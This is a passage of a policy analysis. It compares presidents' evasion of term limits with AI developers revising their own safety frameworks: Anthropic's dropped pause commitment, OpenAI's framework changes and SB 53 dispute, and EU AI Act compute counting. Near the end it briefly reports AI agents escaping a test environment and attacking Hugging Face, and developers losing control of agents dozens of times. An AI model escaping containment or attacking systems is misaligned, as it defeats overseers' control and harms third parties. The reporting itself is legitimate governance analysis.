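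### How dependable a corporate placeholder is

A parent company has more control over a subsidiary than a former president has over his successor. A majority owner can normally vote out the directors and appoint others, while a former president cannot dismiss the current one. The parent also doesn't have to win an election, which is where Moi's and Colom's plans failed. If a government restricts one subsidiary, the parent may have others to use, whereas a country has only one president at a time.

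The bureau's complaint that it kept having to add affiliates to the Entity List fits this reasoning. The complaint is less convincing because the bureau was arguing for a broader rule and did not report how many affiliates had passed goods to a listed owner. Nobody has published a count of corporate attempts, so their success rate cannot be compared with that of the six presidential attempts.

A parent company can lose control of a foreign subsidiary, as Wingtech did with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Wingtech is a Chinese company and was on the US Entity List. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary then told its staff they could disregard instructions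 from the Dutch head office. A parent's votes give it control only if local courts and managers respect them, and the subsidiary's host government may have its own reasons to interfere.

A rented data centre is less dependable than a subsidiary and is a placeholder only in a loose sense. The customer has a contract but no say in who runs the business. An operator that needs American chips has good reason to drop a Chinese customer if it would otherwise, in the words of the November rule, "face future export restrictions". But the customer needs much less from the operator than Putin needed from Medvedev. An AI developer keeps the models it has already trained if the operator ends the service, while a former president whose successor breaks with him may be left with no power.

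Corporate placeholders are also easier to define in law. A regulator can write a test based on ownership or on the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, both of which are usually matters of record. Loyalty is not a matter of record, so Versteeg and colleagues had to rely on what people in each country thought of the successor. Guatemala's ban on relatives comes closest to an ownership test for presidents. It worked because the judges disregarded the divorce, but it would not have stopped Putin from choosing Medvedev, who was not a relative.

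A moratorium or compute cap that applied only to named developers would miss their subsidiaries, as the old Entity List did, and a short time limit would make this gap worse. Putin depended on Medvedev's loyalty for four years, whereas a developer under a six-month moratorium would need a subsidiary's cooperation for only six months. Officials could spend much of that time identifying subsidiaries and adding each one by name, so the rule would have to cover affiliates from its first day.

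## Amending the rule

Amendment changes the term limit itself, unlike the use of a placeholder, which works around a limit that stays in force. Presidents have chosen amendment more often than any other method, in 40 of the 60 attempts to evade term limits since 2000. AI developers also rewrite their own rules. The best-documented case is Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

### How an amendment works

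Most constitutions are amended in similar stages. The president or a group of legislators introduces a bill, and the legislature has to pass it by a supermajority, often two-thirds or three-quarters of all members. Where there are two houses, both usually have to agree. Some constitutions then require a referendum, on every amendment or only on changes to the most important articles. Others require the legislature to vote twice with an election in between, so that voters can vote out the members who supported the change.

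The bill can abolish the limit, allow one more term or lengthen each term. Lengthening is the easiest to defend, because a president who gets seven years instead of five can say he is still serving only two terms.

Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents prefer amendment because it gives them the firmest legal footing. Once it passes, the constitution permits what it used to forbid. Other methods are easier to undo. A later court can overrule the judges who reinterpreted a limit, a placeholder can turn on his patron, and a postponed election eventually has to take place. After an amendment, opponents can restore the limit only by passing another one, usually with the same large majority.

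Even so, 15 of the 40 attempts failed. A president may lack the votes, and he has to seek them in public. Most of these attempts failed because of popular resistance, since an amendment bill gives opponents something definite to organise against. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. A president who fails has also used up political capital and damaged his reputation for nothing.

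A referendum does not always make amendment harder. Grothe and Vaughan report that 95 percent of voters in Tajikistan approved removing term limits in a broadly worded and heavily manipulated referendum in 2016.

### El Salvador, Chad and Zimbabwe

El Salvador's constitution used to require two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, the second by two-thirds, with an election between them. In January 2025 the Legislative Assembly finished changing that procedure so that a single legislature could amend the constitution with the votes of three-quarters of its members. On 31 July it used the new procedure to abolish presidential term limits and lengthen the term from five years to six, by a vote of 57 to 3. It also cut President Nayib Bukele's current term by two years, to 2027, which lets him run for a six-year term sooner.

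Besides requiring a two-stage vote for amendments, the old text prohibited any change to the articles on alternation in the presidency, the rule that the office must change hands. The Assembly amended them anyway. In 2021, its majority had replaced the judges best placed to object.

Chad's army installed Mahamat Idriss Déby as leader in 2021 after his father's death. Voters approved a new constitution in December 2023 with a limit of two five-year terms, and Déby won the presidency under it in May 2024. In October 2025 parliament abolished the limit and lengthened the term to seven years, without another referendum. The limit would not have forced Déby out until 2034. A study that starts from expiring final terms, as Versteeg and colleagues' does, would not include an amendment this early until years later, if at all.

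President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed Zimbabwe's bill into law on 7 July 2026. The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed it 75 to 4 and the National Assembly 226 to 41, both well above the required two-thirds. Mnangagwa's second and last term was due to end in 2028 and now runs to 2030. Xinhua's *Zimbabwean president signs constitutional amendment bill into law* (2026) notes that the terms of parliament and local authorities also increase from five years to seven, so the legislators who voted for the bill gave themselves two more years as well. Parliament will now elect the president, whom voters previously elected directly.

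The two-term limit is still in Zimbabwe's constitution. Critics say the changes needed a referendum, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe's Mnangagwa Signs Controversial Term Extension Law* (2026). Doug Coltart, a human rights lawyer, fears that a president elected by parliament could also claim a new seven-year term.

Ginsburg and colleagues expect that changing a term limit will require a higher level of support. This requirement offered little protection in these three countries, because the president's side already controlled enough seats in parliament to meet it. Voters did not get a direct say on the change in any of the three.

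### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes in detail how Anthropic's policy changed.

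The original policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If those safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. The company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

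A footnote to Anthropic's commitment contained an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the clause so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate the risk. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could now be reason enough, so for more than a year before Anthropic dropped the commitment, it depended on what rivals did.

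Version 2.0 also lengthened the maximum interval between tests for dangerous capabilities from three months to six. Anthropic made this change to avoid rushed work. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of testing three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. The policy still required earlier testing if a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) increased fourfold.

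The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that one set was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

Version 2.2, released in May 2025, removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, had to stop. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that same month. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but the company narrowed the security standard just as it had to meet it.

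Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Most of the table below comes from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Required safeguards for each capability level, with a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider escape clause; testing interval goes from three months to six |
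| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that does AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment; new safety roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; confirms that the company may still choose to pause |
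| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see the complete risk reports |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

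### What replaced it

Version 3.0 divides safeguards into those Anthropic will apply whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 protection is in the first group. At higher capability levels, the old policy required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. This is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". It has met at least one of them early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bug bounty, and finished on 6 October 2026. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is carrying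 on.

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, it will delay until it can too. The appendix requires no delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the general commitment. Anthropic itself also decides which situation it is in.

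"Highly capable" depends on the AI research threshold, which Anthropic has revised twice since February. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the current policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Version 3.1 clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

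### Two readings of version 3.0

Critics say Anthropic kept its promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it began to constrain the company. The dates partly support them. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in version 3.0. Between the two dates, though, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks, so it did not skip the analysis entirely.

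Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement of version 3.0. First, capability thresholds had proved hard to measure. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The policy adds that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

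Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also defends it by arguing that one firm's pause achieves little if its rivals continue. He calls the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version, and he doubts that sufficient regulation is likely. Another argument for the change is that a company has a motive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so may force it to stop work.

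Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the change but became more positive. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the escape clause gave it a way out. They think openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the clause, which would have tempted the company to play down the extra risk from its own models. They value the new reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Yet they think Anthropic is more likely to release an unacceptably risky model without the commitment, and they fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Nine months later, Amodei partly did so with his proposals for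 a law.

Events in November partly test both readings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself, though it was unsure.

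This supports the argument about honesty, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. It also supports the critics, because version 2.2 called for security against state-level thieves at the equivalent threshold, and a pause if that security was not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise less than nine months before it might have applied.

Anthropic then delayed its next model by six weeks anyway. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and not a response to any incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 extra employees from building models to safety and security work. A company can evidently pause without a rule that requires it, but it then chooses how long the pause lasts. Under the old commitment, the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were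 ready.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, Ortutay reports. This is weak evidence that a pause does a company little financial harm, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend and may have moved the price. A year's delay would also affect the company's position very differently.

### OpenAI's revision

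OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on those of its competitors. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, barred it from releasing any model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing any model whose risk stayed "critical". In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to let itself adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

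The clause is similar to Anthropic's from six months earlier, but OpenAI attached more conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI itself judges whether nearly all of these conditions are met, though an announcement would at least let outsiders see that it had used the clause.

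The same revision dropped persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, from the risks the framework tracks and left it to other company policies. These changes came ten months before version 3.0, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused them. Both companies had concluded that whether they kept strict safeguards would depend on what their rivals did.

### Where the parallel is weak

Mnangagwa's second term had a known end, and he extended it two years beforehand. Anthropic's pause was conditional, so it might have begun in 2026, much later, or never, and it would have ended whenever the safeguards were ready. Nobody can therefore show that the company acted just before a deadline, only that the condition was probably getting closer.

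The procedures differ even more. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The policy does not require a supermajority or a vote by anyone outside the company, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Nine versions in under three years suggest that amendment is easy. No failed attempt is on record, but any proposal the board rejected would probably stay private, so a success rate like the one for presidents cannot be calculated.

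Anthropic also has an excuse that a president lacks. If it pauses, its lead may pass to a company that never made the promise, whereas a president's successor takes over the same powers under the same constitution.

### Learning or evasion

Some revision is necessary. The 2023 policy relied on guesses about what models would be able to do three years later, and a framework that nobody could change would preserve the mistakes in those guesses. A revision is easier to accept as learning if it responds to information that was unavailable before and changes no more than that information justifies.

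The longer testing interval passes the first part of that test. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule led to hurried evaluations. But a company that was three days late did not obviously need three extra months, and AI now advances much more in six months than it did in 2024.

The case for version 3.0 is more mixed. Anthropic did discover that thresholds were hard to measure, but it already had an answer, which was to apply the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. It already knew about the problem of competition. By its own account, it recognised in 2023 that it probably could not build some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed. It later learned that this hope had failed. That is a reason to reconsider the promise, but people had relied on it because it seemed to cover exactly the case in which that help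 did not come.

Williams and Freund rightly credit Anthropic for explaining itself, but openness does not prove good faith, because presidents who amend a constitution also act in public. A better sign is that some revisions restrict the company, whereas presidents rarely amend a constitution to shorten their own stay. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust new powers over outside reviews.

For a presidency, a simpler check is whether the change benefits the sitting president. A country may decide, for good reasons, that five years is too short a term, but it can give the longer term to the next president. El Salvador, Chad and Zimbabwe all let the sitting president benefit.

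### Entrenchment and delayed effect

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a larger majority, a second vote after an election or a referendum. El Salvador required a second vote after an election and banned amendments to the rule on alternation in the presidency. Its experience suggests that the amendment procedure needs at least as much protection as the term limit, because otherwise a governing party can relax the procedure first. Even with that protection, entrenchment is weak against a president whose party and its allies hold 57 of 60 legislative seats and have chosen the judges.

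Another remedy allows the change but prevents the people who make it from benefiting. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. Members can still vote for a raise, but voters get a chance to remove them before they receive it. The equivalent for term limits is a clause that applies any extension only to future presidents.

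Zimbabwe has such a clause. Section 328 of its 2013 constitution provides that an amendment extending a term limit does not apply to anyone who has already held the office, and only a referendum can change that section. The government argued that the bill lengthened the term and left the term limit alone. The Constitutional Court had accepted a similar distinction in 2021, when it allowed the chief justice to stay past the old retirement age because an age limit was not a term limit. A clause that reserves extensions for successors therefore has to cover every way of adding time, including longer terms, and needs a court willing to apply it.

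Anthropic, for example, could entrench its framework by requiring the Trust to approve any change that weakens it. Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval to choose outside reviewers, but only has to consult the Trust about the policy those reviewers help to check. Some laws now require AI developers to publish changes to their frameworks, but publishing a change does not delay it.

A successor clause would not work for a company, because the company that loosened a rule would still be the one to benefit when it built its next model. The delay would have to be a fixed period instead. A developer could promise that weaker commitments take effect a year after it announces them, while stricter ones apply at once. Managers would then find it harder to drop a safeguard for a model they were about to train, and critics, customers and legislators would have a year to respond.

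With such a rule, Anthropic's old commitments would have stayed in force until 24 February 2027. When the company decided in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, it would have had to put the stronger security in place, pause, or publicly invoke the escape clause against a named competitor or group of competitors. It might well have invoked the clause, since rivals were close behind. But it would have had to defend that choice with respect to a specific danger at that time, which is harder than explaining in general terms why a promise is out of date.

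## Restarting the count and reinterpreting the limit

A president can escape a term limit without removing it from the constitution, either by arguing that his earlier terms don't count or by asking a court to rule that the limit can't be applied. In both cases, the outcome depends largely on who interprets the text.

### New constitutions and old terms

Alberto Fujimori of Peru set the pattern for the first method. He won the presidency in 1990 under a constitution that banned immediate re-election. In 1992 he closed Congress with the army's help, and a new constitution the next year allowed two consecutive five-year terms. He won again in 1995, and that term should have been his last. But in 1996 his supporters in Congress passed a law of "authentic interpretation" that counted only terms begun under the new constitution. Three judges of the Constitutional Tribunal held that the law could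 not apply to Fujimori, and Congress dismissed them. He won a third term in 2000, in an election widely seen as unfair, and fled to Japan that November amid a corruption scandal.

This is the blank slate theory. It has a respectable legal basis, because laws normally apply to the future and a new constitution formally creates a new presidency. The objection is that ten years in power do the same damage under two constitutions as under one.

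Versteeg and colleagues found eight uses of the theory since 2000, five of them as the main method of evasion. The president won the legal argument in all eight cases, and a constitutional court endorsed it in five. The most extreme case is Sudan, where Omar al-Bashir took power in a coup in 1989. New constitutions in 1998 and 2005 each allowed a president two five-year terms. His first term that counted toward the 2005 limit began in 2010, after he had been in power for 21 years.

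The perfect success rate is slightly misleading. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the Constitutional Council that his first term did not count, but he lost the 2012 election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre. If success means staying in office, the theory worked in four of the five cases where it was the main method.

Versteeg and colleagues doubt that many presidents write a new constitution just to restart the count, because an assembly that can rewrite everything is hard to control. When Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, for example, the result included the country's first presidential term limit. A new constitution usually has other purposes, and the president uses the restart when he reaches his limit.

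Alassane Ouattara was in his second term as president of Côte d'Ivoire when voters approved a new constitution in 2016. Both the old and the new texts allowed two five-year terms, so his opponents argued that the same limit had continued. Ouattara at first said he would leave in 2020 and backed his prime minister, Amadou Gon Coulibaly, as his successor. Gon Coulibaly died that July, and Ouattara decided to run. The Constitutional Council accepted his candidacy, and he won an election that the main opposition parties boycotted. He won again in 2025 and is now in his fourth term, which he counts as his second under the new constitution.

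Restarting the count does not protect a president from being removed by other means. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to win a third term in October 2020, but Grothe and Vaughan recount that the army removed him in 2021.

### Russia and Togo

Russia restarted the count in 2020 without replacing its constitution. An amendment deleted the word "consecutive" from the two-term limit, which now caps presidents at two terms in a lifetime. A second provision excluded terms served before the change. Putin could therefore run in 2024, and did. He can run again in 2030, and winning would keep him in office until 2036.

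Fujimori and Ouattara had to rely on constitutions that didn't specify whether earlier terms counted. Putin's supporters wrote into the constitution that his did not, which left his opponents with no legal argument. They also made the limit stricter for every president after him, the reverse of the remedy in which a change benefits only future presidents.

Faure Gnassingbé of Togo has avoided term limits in two ways. He became president in 2005. A 2019 amendment introduced a limit of two five-year terms but did not count his earlier terms, which would have let him stay until 2030. In 2024 the National Assembly adopted a new constitution that made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave executive power to a president of the Council of Ministers, whom voters do not elect. Gnassingbé took the new post, which has no term limit, in May 2025.

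The Togolese presidency still has a term limit, but the limit no longer matters much because the power has moved to another office. Grothe and Vaughan call both this and Putin's move to prime minister "castling". Gnassingbé is more secure than Putin was, because Togo's new president has little power to use against him, whereas Medvedev could have dismissed Putin.

### Bolivia's court removes a limit and restores it

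Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed a president two consecutive five-year terms. Evo Morales had been in office since 2006, and a transitional provision stated that terms served before the new constitution would count toward the limit. In 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal nevertheless held that Morales's first term did not count, reasoning that Bolivia had been refounded as a new state and that he had cut the term short to face a new election. Versteeg and colleagues write that the legality of his 2014 candidacy was never seriously in doubt, which is hard to reconcile with the transitional provision.

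Morales won in 2014 and wanted to run again in 2019. He first tried to amend the constitution, but voters narrowly rejected the proposal in a February 2016 referendum. His party then asked the Tribunal to set the limit aside, and it agreed in November 2017, on two main grounds.

The first was human rights. Bolivia's constitution ranks certain human-rights treaties above its own provisions where they give people stronger rights. Article 23 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects the right to take part in politics and lists the grounds on which a law may restrict it, which include age, nationality and criminal conviction but not previous terms in office. The Tribunal concluded that the limit violated the rights of the politicians it excluded.

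The second ground was the drafters' intent, to which the constitution requires the Tribunal to give preference. The judges found that the constituent assembly had originally planned to allow unlimited re-election and had accepted limits only as a compromise to get the constitution approved. They treated the earlier plan as the real intention, although term limits appear in four articles of the constitution.

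The treaty argument is the better of the two, because the list in Article 23 does omit term limits. But it is too broad, since the same reading would prevent Bolivia from requiring candidates to gather signatures or join a party list. Accepting the argument from intent would undo almost any negotiated text, because one side can usually show that it first wanted something else.

Versteeg and colleagues explain the ruling by who chose the judges. Bolivians elect them, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of a legislature that Morales's party dominated. A president who relies on the courts needs the support of only a small group of lawyers, rather than great popularity or a large majority for an amendment. In Versteeg and colleagues' data, courts played some part in 30 percent of successful overstays. They usually helped the president, and only a few blocked one.

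In their 2020 paper, Versteeg and colleagues suggested that a government could ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has the final word on the Convention, for an opinion on the treaty argument. Colombia had already asked for one in October 2019. The court answered in 2021 that there is no human right to unlimited re-election and that term limits are compatible with the Convention. In December 2023, Bolivia's Tribunal followed that opinion, abandoned its 2017 position and held that nobody may serve more than two terms, consecutive or not. Morales was not on the ballot in 2025.

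The reversal came too late to keep Morales out of the 2019 election. The regional court's opinion had made the 2017 argument much harder to defend, but the political incentives had also changed. By 2023 Morales had fallen out with President Luis Arce, who benefited from his exclusion, and the judges had just extended their own expiring terms after the country failed to hold judicial elections on time.

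In 2015 Burundi's Constitutional Court allowed President Pierre Nkurunziza to seek a third term without striking out any of the constitution's text. The constitution provided that the president "is elected by universal direct suffrage" for five years, renewable once. Nkurunziza argued that his first term did not count because parliament had chosen him in 2005, under a special procedure for the first president after the civil war. The drafters had probably meant only to describe how presidents are elected, but the literal wording supported his argument, and the court accepted it. The court's vice-president had fled the country shortly before the ruling, citing death threats.

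### When a modified AI model counts as new

Developers keep changing their models after the first training run, so an AI rule that refers to a model raises a similar question about whether further training creates a new one. If it does, the compute count may start again from zero. Otherwise, the earlier compute remains in the total.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just under 10^25, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer later trains the same model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

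| How the runs are counted | Compute compared with the threshold | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 9 × 10^24, then 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Together | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The model and its abilities are the same in both rows. Fujimori's two terms raised the same question of whether to count them together. Together they came to ten years and used up his limit, but if they were counted separately, he could serve another five.

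Under the AI Act, the count is cumulative. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after release, is part of the same model. Giving the model a new name would not restart the count. The developer in the example would therefore be over the threshold and would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

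The answer can change if a different company does the further training. Many businesses adapt models that others have built, and the Commission did not want each of them to take on the duties of a model developer. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

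In the example, one-third of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 3 × 10^24. The second company used only 2 × 10^24, so on this test it has not made a new model. The first company has done no further training and remains below the threshold. A model trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could then exist without either company accepting the extra duties. The Commission could still respond, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute.

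A chain of companies would widen the gap. Suppose three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they receive, and each compares its own run only with that model. None reaches one-third, but the final model has about 2.2 times the original compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). Doing this just to avoid some paperwork would be expensive, and nobody is known to have tried it. Companies would have a stronger reason to try it under a strict compute cap.

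### Models and systems already on the market

Grandfathering exempts whatever existed before a rule's start date. The developer then has the opposite interest and wants the modified product to count as the old one, because a new product would not be exempt.

The AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems differently. Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet the Act's requirements since 2 August 2025, but models on the EU market before that date have a two-year grace period, until 2 August 2027. The Commission considers later work by the same developer part of the same model, which prevents the developer from restarting the compute count. This view could also help a developer that keeps improving a model first released in early 2025, because it can argue that the improved version still has until August 2027.

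High-risk AI systems are those used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, or as safety components in certain regulated products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption has no end date for private users, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

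The EU's 2026 amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The cut-off for grandfathering moved with them. A hiring system first sold in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but can now stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. When the Commission proposed the amendments, it explained that a company that has sold even one unit before the cut-off can go on selling identical ones. Some systems may therefore never have to comply, although the rules were delayed by only 16 months or a year.

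Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Act, equate it with a "substantial modification". This is a change that affects the system's compliance or purpose and that the developer did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules. A grandfathered system never had to go through that assessment, so it is unclear what a later change should be compared with, and the developer will usually be the first to decide.

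Such an exemption can also discourage improvements. The US Clean Air Act applied strict standards to new power plants, but to old ones only if their owners modified them. Owners kept old coal plants running for decades and fought long court cases over whether a repair was routine maintenance or a modification. A company with a grandfathered hiring system has a similar reason to avoid a redesign, even one that would make the system fairer.

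### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

Morales needed a court to reinterpret the limit, but a developer that writes its own safety framework usually interprets the wording itself. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has limited that freedom by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and by prohibiting misleading statements about compliance.

In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI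 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had given its answer on the day of release, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability required the safeguards. It explained that it had meant to require them only when this capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough of that ability, and it promised to clarify the wording in later versions of the framework.

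The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the autonomy, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the rule's purpose. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of a long task is less likely to escape from its developer or sabotage research unnoticed. The company also disclosed its interpretation without waiting for someone to find the problem.

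The evidence on autonomy was weaker. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. The same system card reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, and that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it couldn't rule that level out, but treated the lack of firm evidence of long-range autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards.

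OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after they happened, and would not be adequate if the framework required safeguards against these risks. On the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to delay, build better safeguards or change the framework. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. By calling its position a clarification, OpenAI could apply it at once and revise the text later.

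No regulator or court has published a finding on the complaint. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has since acted against OpenAI over a different incident, in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state's formal investigation concerned that incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued in November, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

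The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. It also cites the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The attack involved other models and can't settle what the framework meant in February, but it makes the danger the disputed safeguards were meant to address seem less remote than it did then.

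The attack led to another argument over wording. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. In September, it rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical".

By then the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches of SB 53 that year. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers for the three major releases that followed. OpenAI responded that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and that the newer document explained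 how its practices fit the regulations. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so assessing a model under it does not fulfill OpenAI's promise. This complaint is harder to answer than the first because it depends less on an ambiguous phrase.

### Writing a limit that is harder to restart

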